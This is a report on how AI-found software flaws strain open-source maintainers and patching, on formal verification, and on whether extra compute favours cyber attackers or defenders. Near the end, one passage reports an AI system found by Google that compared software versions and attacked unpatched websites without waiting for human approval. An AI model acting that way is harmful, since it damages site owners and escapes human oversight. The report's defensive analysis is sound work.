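Garrity's stronger point is about duplicates, which rose in the ledger from two in September to 1,670 in November. While a finding waits for review, someone else may discover and repair the same flaw, which would make the review wasted effort. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 cataloged flaws it attributes to Anthropic. Most of these flaws may be unimportant, or maintainers may have repaired them before attackers found them.

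### The load on maintainers

Many important open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that security mail to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has risen from about 9 to 70 messages a month. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design repairs.

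Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers receive findings that no person has checked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes the service, OSS Scanner, which launched in October. In a trial, security professionals assessed 97 findings that the scanner rated high or critical. They judged 85 ready to report. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. A working demonstration of the flaw helps most, because an engineer can verify it immediately.

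The experience of curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data, was more mixed. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from the scanner on November 5. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

About 91% of the reports described a real problem, close to the confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% described what curl considers a security flaw. The difference is partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity flaw. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they present too many bugs as vulnerabilities, and he complains that they are always too long. He is considering leaving the program if the findings remain so trivial.

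curl is an unusually hard target because experts and automatic tools have examined it for years. In May, a scan with Mythos Preview led to only one confirmed flaw, also of low severity, as Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reported. Other researchers kept finding more. By November the project had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026.

curl's maintainers had stopped accepting security reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, recalls that they felt relief within days and returned to work that the reports had pushed aside. No emergency came up during the break. In the autumn, they received a report of a much more serious flaw, so they brought a release forward to October 14 to fix it and 21 others.

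### Writing and testing repairs

In DARPA's competition, systems submitted their patches after 45 minutes on average. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program's normal functions, and the organizers tested it with the crash-causing inputs that any team had found. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 80% of those they found and 68% of the total. They also patched 11 real flaws, all in Java programs and none in C. These figures combine the results of seven systems, so they do not show how often any one system's patches were correct.

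Repairs take longer in ordinary open-source projects than in competitions. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average was probably longer, because Anthropic's program was only a few months old and the figure left out flaws that hadn't yet been patched. Maintainers have to understand the flaw, choose a repair that doesn't disrupt other software and prepare a release, while an AI system in a competition only has to pass the tests.

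Stenberg found a few of the scanner's proposed patches almost exactly right, but more often people had to work out the repair themselves. In the completely wrong report, the scanner proposed replacing correct code with code that had the flaw it was warning about. More compute would let an AI system write several patches and discard those that fail the tests. But a test catches only the mistakes its author anticipated, so someone who knows the project still has to review the patches that pass.

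Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't have to coordinate with volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Between May 22 and November 2, open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 23 a week, while Anthropic sent them about 149 new reports a week. The backlog grew, and the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, partly because many reports were recent.

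### Installing repairs

A patch protects nobody until users install it. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). If discovering a flaw took 30 days, repairing it 14 and installing the patch 40, AI that made discovery ten times as fast would cut the total only from 84 days to 57.

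Some organizations don't know which software they need to update. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power infrastructure company that had found an old copy of curl's library on a Windows computer and wanted the curl project to upgrade it. The project couldn't help, because thousands of Windows applications use the library and any of them might have installed that copy. Replacing it with the wrong version could have crashed the application that used it.

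Companies test patches before installing them for the same reason, and rushing this step is risky. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The official explanation therefore links only the NSA's outage to hurried patching.

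Several companies are trying to supply the missing labor. Red Hat and IBM have announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. The security company Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers to a similar plan and wants to take over projects whose maintainers have left.

### Proving that software lacks certain flaws

Testing can reveal a flaw but can't show that none remain, because even a small program has too many possible inputs to try. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all of them. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program satisfies it, and a small, separate program checks every step. Users still have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the author of the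 proof.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. AI suits this work because proofs can be checked automatically, with immediate and reliable results. A model can try thousands of proofs and discard the failures without anyone reading them, so extra compute should help more here than with ordinary repairs.

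In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points, where tests pass data to a library, would not lead to a crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the corrected version safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary fuzzing would have been very unlikely to trigger it.

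The proofs apply to the finished machine code, so they also rule out specified errors that the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, might introduce. But the code was for RISC-V processors, and the guarantee does not cover the same library compiled for another type of processor. The proofs also assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and programs that do only one thing at a time. Where Claude had to repair a library first, users get the proven version only if they install the repair.

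A proof that a program cannot crash also doesn't show that its answers are correct. "Never crash" is an easy specification to write because it is the same for almost every program, while a rule such as who may read a file varies between programs. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use an application. In Anthropic's logic bug test, knowing the rule also made bugs easier to find, and Mythos 5 found far more of them when researchers provided it.

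Trying to prove that code meets a good specification can reveal bugs that a model's code review misses. Category Labs reports that verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

Another way to prevent flaws is to use a programming language, such as Rust, that rules out common memory errors. AI has made switching languages much cheaper. One group said it had spent $8,600 to have AI agents rewrite curl's 185,000 lines of C in Rust. But Stenberg estimates that Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 security flaws of 2026. In the roughly three weeks the agents took, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs, and the rewrite included none of those fixes. Anyone who adopts such a rewrite also has to keep maintaining it.

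### Flaws in cryptography

Finding flaws in cryptographic software is particularly valuable because other programs rely on that software to protect data and confirm identities. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The developers could repair it with a normal update because the mistake was in their code, not in the mathematics.

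If the mathematical method itself becomes unsafe, patching one library is not enough. Organizations have to replace the method everywhere, and the systems at both ends of a connection must support the new one. One such change is the move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for it in August 2024. As with ordinary patches, much of the remaining work is finding and updating old systems.

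### Giving defenders stronger models first

Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. Anthropic (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first members. At the time, the company thought no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. In June it expanded the program and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and deploying the patches.

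In August, Anthropic let Claude Security customers scan code with Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), these customers receive the model's findings but can't give it instructions directly. This makes the model harder to misuse, though a list of unrepaired flaws is still dangerous if attackers get it. The company also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. By October it had a vetted-access program with three tiers.

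OpenAI reserves more permissive versions of its models for approved professionals and also distinguishes between kinds of work. The public version of GPT-6 Astra can review code for flaws, write patches and analyze likely threats. Defensive work is hard to separate from offensive work because a working exploit, which an attacker could use, is also the quickest way for a maintainer to confirm a flaw.

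Early access helps most where people are available to act on the findings. OSS Scanner is meant for established projects whose maintainers already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. Some critical projects have only a few unpaid maintainers or none, so they are the least likely to qualify.

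## Whether more compute favours attackers or defenders

In theory, a large enough increase in compute favours defenders, because a program has a limited number of flaws and defenders can repair the ones they find. Slow repairs can cancel this advantage, and organisations took longer to install them in 2025. Figures up to mid-2026 show no clear shift to either side. Attackers exploited fewer flaws before the flaws became public, but more in the month afterwards.

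The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, often expressed as the amount an attacker must spend to overcome a given level of spending on defense. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that AI will not tip this balance the same way everywhere. If AI made all cyber work cheaper, defenders would save the most because they spend the most, but attackers could afford more attacks. If those attacks stole more data but caused fewer long shutdowns of critical systems, it would be unclear which side had gained.

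### A program with twenty flaws

The main theoretical argument for defenders comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They modeled the search for zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. The defender searches first, then finds and repairs D of them. The attacker has enough compute to find A of the original 20, but can use only those that the defender missed. If both searches find flaws at random, the expected number of usable flaws is

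A × (20 − D) / 20

If a system has 20 flaws and each side has enough compute to find 5, the defender leaves 15. The attacker has a 25% chance of finding each of those, so it finds 3.75 on average. That average rises to 5 when each side can find 10, then falls to 3.2 when each can find 16 and to zero when each can find all 20. Extra compute helps the attacker at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender because few flaws are left for the attacker to find.

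The model assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker strikes. The table adds two versions with slower patching.

| Flaws each side can find | Usable flaws, all repaired in time | Usable flaws, half repaired in time | Usable flaws, at most five repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 4.4 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

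When patching is slow, the attacker keeps gaining as compute grows. If the defender repairs a share q of the flaws it finds, the attacker does best when each side can find 10/q flaws. That is 10 flaws if the defender repairs everything it finds, and 20 or more if it repairs half or less. In the second case, extra compute for both sides never helps the defender. The last column is closer to the situation of a small volunteer project, which can repair only a limited number of flaws a month, however many it learns about.

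An attacker may need only one flaw. If the defender repairs 19 of 20 flaws, an attacker with the same compute still has a 95% chance of finding the last one. Layered defenses, which Lohn considers promising, make the defender's task easier, because if an attack requires three different flaws, the defender is safe once only two remain.

### How well the model fits real software

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both used the same AI model and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have nothing left to exploit at any level of compute, provided the defender made repairs promptly. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to make the two sides' discoveries overlap more, which would help defenders. Before AI searches became common, the best study they knew of suggested that attackers rarely rediscovered a flaw that a defender had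 found. The 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger by November 2026 suggest that overlap is now more common, although most of the other finders were probably defenders too.

The model also leaves out new flaws. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them, and Lohn expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of code that needs protection. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) describes the supply of flaws in sufficiently complex software as effectively inexhaustible. If so, defenders may never reach the point where more compute helps them.

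So far, better models have kept finding more software flaws. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as with an earlier model, so the earlier search had missed most of them. Researchers could use the overlap between independent searches to estimate how many flaws remain. If two searches find 10 flaws each and 5 are the same, the program has about 20 in total (10 × 10 / 5), of which about 5 are still undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if the models tend to miss the same flaws.

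Even flawless software would stop only some attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that software exploits began 32% of the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. In 11%, attackers tricked people over the phone. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument does not cover that kind of attack, because an organization cannot permanently fix its employees' judgment.

### Why defenders may not keep up

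Withers argues that the cost of running advanced AI could favor attackers. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but a long AI search uses compute for every system it examines. If a thorough search of one program costs $5,000, a company that uses 500 programs would need $2.5 million to check them all, while an attacker could choose one and spend $5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar point about critical infrastructure, arguing that an adversary needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders must deal with every flaw.

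Defenders can share much of this cost. If 10,000 companies use the same program, its developer can search it for vulnerabilities once, at 50 cents per company. This doesn't work for software or network settings that only one organization uses, but checking those may still be affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the small Zero Energy network cost $168. Many organizations would spend more on fixing what such a test found than on the test itself.

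Some equipment is hard to fix, however much defenders spend. Lohn points to flaws in hardware and to systems that administrators must shut down to update. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) analyzed records from the security company Qualys on flaws that attackers are known to have used. About 9% of the individual cases, or 47 million, had no near-term prospect of repair. Lohn recommends developing ways to patch systems while they run and disconnecting equipment that doesn't need the internet.

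Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because the changed code shows them where the flaw was. Comparing two versions of a program used to be slow. In November 2026, Google reported finding an AI system that did this around the clock and attacked websites that had not installed the fixes, without waiting for a person's approval. Google did not show that all the system's attacks worked. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that comparing versions is easier for AI than looking for an unknown flaw, because there is much less code to read.

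Defenders may have little time to respond, as an earlier campaign shows. Four days after a security notice about PaperCut, a program for managing printers, an attacker began preparing an automated attack and reached the first victim less than four hours later. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, the security company GreyNoise identified 395 affected organizations in 48 countries. The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of them, or 3%, so other defenses may have limited the damage even at organizations that hadn't installed the patch.

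Defenders' speed matters more if each successful attack attracts other attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the attackers targeting a flaw as a population that can grow until the flaw is patched. If that population doubled every week, it would be 8 times as large after three weeks and 64 times as large after six. The model treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, so defenders with enough patching capacity can still fall behind if they find flaws too slowly.

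### The cost of mistakes

Attackers can also tolerate more failures. A wrong patch can shut down a hospital's computers, while a failed attack usually costs the attacker a little money. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI therefore doesn't have to be an expert hacker to be useful to criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the lack of standard quality checks makes it hard for defenders in critical sectors to adopt AI, a constraint that attackers don't face.

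But defenders can penalise failed attempts. They can slow down suspicious connections, lock accounts after several wrong passwords, and require a person to approve the deletion of important files. Lohn notes that such measures limit an attacker's speed without limiting the defender's. Rapid AI attacks can also be easy to notice. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* cites recent reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC that describe telltale bursts of activity.

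Refusing to pay also raises the attacker's cost per ransom collected. In Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. If each successful break-in costs a criminal $1,200, including failed attempts, and 31% of victims pay, the criminal spends about $3,900 for each ransom collected. That is still much less than most ransoms a company might pay, so refusal alone is unlikely to stop such attacks.

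Defenders have had a modest lead in contests between AI systems. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a defender who patches half the flaws may still leave a way in. When the researchers required defenders to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With so few contests, this doesn't show that the sides were equal, and either could have had a small advantage.

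### How long defenders have before a capability spreads

The newest models usually reach well-funded companies and vetted security professionals first. Others gain similar abilities later, as developers learn to produce them with less compute. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the same ability sixfold a year, matching that run two years later would take 1/36 of the compute and cost $3.9 million. The cost would be about $15 million if the yearly improvement were threefold and $1.4 million if it were tenfold. Cheaper chips would lower these costs further, but a developer would also have to pay for experiments and data.

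The price of running a model of a given ability has also fallen, by at least tenfold a year since 2020 according to Withers. At that rate, an attack that costs $168 today would cost less than $2 in two years.

AISI measured how quickly cyber abilities reach open-weight models. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't recall the copies or stop users from removing its safeguards.

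Faster progress at the frontier can shorten open-weight developers' lag and leave defenders with less time, even if the leading developer keeps the same advantage in compute. Suppose an open-weight developer uses the same methods as the leader but a fifth of the training compute. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the open-weight developer is 8.4 months behind. If it grows 30-fold a year, from fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, the lag is 5.7 months.

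The gap may also widen again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was better at developing exploits than the previous best open-weight model, but much worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block exploit development.

### Whether that is long enough

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of Verizon's study, reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully is 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. A typical organization could thus install a patch well within the gap of four to seven months if the patch were available at the start. But someone must first find the flaw, confirm it and write the patch.

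By early November, nearly seven months after defenders got early access to Mythos Preview, volunteer maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, though many of the reports were recent. That head start was too short for the maintainers, but an organization that only had to install an existing patch would have had plenty of time.

Many organizations don't install available patches. In Verizon's data, organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38%. In the Qualys data, 35% of individual cases were still open 28 days after a flaw joined the list, compared with 27% the year before. Abbasi attributes the decline not to less effort but to the number of cases, which rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organizations closed more cases in 2025 than in any previous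 year. Qualys sells tools for managing such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but Verizon also blames the number of flaws.

These figures mostly cover 2025, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue and finds that it grows substantially when AI speeds up discovery and attacks but not repairs. For example, a team that can repair 12 flaws a week keeps up if 10 arrive. If AI quadruples arrivals to 40 and repairs stay at 12, the backlog grows by 28 a week. Quadrupling repair capacity to 48 would let the team keep up again.

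How long defenders stay ahead also depends on keeping closed models out of attackers' hands. The NCSC has found attackers using illegally resold access to these models, and those attackers may not be behind at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that defenders with a better model can often counter attackers with a weaker one, but not if the weaker model is already good enough and the task favors the attacker. For example, a stronger model does little to protect an unpatched machine until someone uses the model to fix or isolate it.

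### Who gains

Large software companies are best placed to benefit. They often get the newest models early, can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and can send updates directly to users. An article in Lawfare argues that large organizations also benefit more from automated monitoring because their bigger networks give it more data. In that view, AI will help attackers least against large, well-funded targets.

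A large company may still depend on weaker suppliers. Verizon found that the share of breaches involving a third party had risen 60% in a year, to nearly half. A company that patches its own systems within days can therefore lose data through a supplier that takes months.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organizations that are slow to adopt new technology. AI helps their attackers immediately, while their defenses still depend on a few busy people. Small organizations benefit when a supplier finds a flaw and updates their software automatically, but they have nobody to deal with old equipment or software that no longer gets updates. Cheap models could help some of them, though someone must still set the models up and act on their warnings. *Certifying Ghosts* cites a small model that an organization can run on its own computers. In tests, it matched a frontier model's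 defensive results, and in one complex scenario it detected an attacker ten times faster.

Criminals who don't care which organization they attack gain the most when attempts take little effort, because they can move on when one fails. Lohn expects AI to bring in less skilled attackers and to make attacks harder to trace, for example by removing clues in how the code is written. But if AI hardens most systems, beginners with a good model could do worse than beginners do now with today's tools.

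States may spend months preparing to enter one network. In Mandiant's data, the median intrusion in a group combining espionage with North Korean workers hired under false identities went undetected for 122 days. Withers attributes the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to the long preparation they need, since a military planner can't know months ahead which system will matter. If AI could prepare an attack in days, cyberattacks would be more useful in war, and governments would have less time to prevent escalation. According to the Lawfare article, AI is likely to calm conflict between states in general, because well-defended targets will become harder to attack, but attackers might then take greater risks for a single dramatic success.

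Access to the best models also matters for defending states. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a country could lose access through another government's export controls while its enemies keep theirs. The NCSC holds that AI can improve security overall if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers do.

### Measuring the balance

If AI helped attackers find flaws before defenders did, the number of zero-days used in attacks should rise. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, with no clear trend. The count excludes attacks that nobody noticed and ends before the most capable models appeared.

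Newer figures from the security company VulnCheck also show when attackers first used each flaw. The table is based on the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| First known use by attackers | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |
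| Number of flaws | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws that attackers used by the end of the first month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, but in 2026 more of that use came after publication. This would happen if defenders were finding more flaws first while attackers were learning to exploit published flaws faster. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. However, the 23% is only a return to VulnCheck's figure for 2024, so it may not be the start of a trend.

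The median time from publication to known use also fell, from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Nearly two-fifths of the flaws were in use within a month, before a typical organization would have finished patching, even though the 80-day median is longer than the median patching time of 43 days. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity nevertheless thinks the evidence so far suggests that frontier models help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws first.

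Mandiant's estimate is much more alarming, with attackers in 2025 starting to use a flaw an average of 7 days before its patch. This is a mean, so a few flaws that attackers used long before a patch can pull the average to before the patch date. Mandiant also mainly sees cases that victims ask it to investigate. In March 2026 it still did not regard AI as the direct cause of the previous year's breaches. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers.

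Counts of flaws don't measure harm, since one flaw may affect a single office and another thousands of hospitals. Loss figures would be more useful, but they are very rough. Lohn cites losses and damage of trillions of dollars a year, while Withers cites hundreds of billions, or more than $1 trillion with indirect costs such as security spending. A 20% rise in losses would be too small to detect given the gap between these estimates. Single events also distort annual totals. The 2017 NotPetya attack alone caused over $10 billion in damage.

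Ransomware made up 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 44%, but a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that total losses rose. Reported attacks can also increase because organizations detect more of them. In Mandiant's cases, 52% of victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. To distinguish an increase in attacks from better detection, researchers would need losses from a fixed group of organizations over several years, with records of how quickly each installed its patches.
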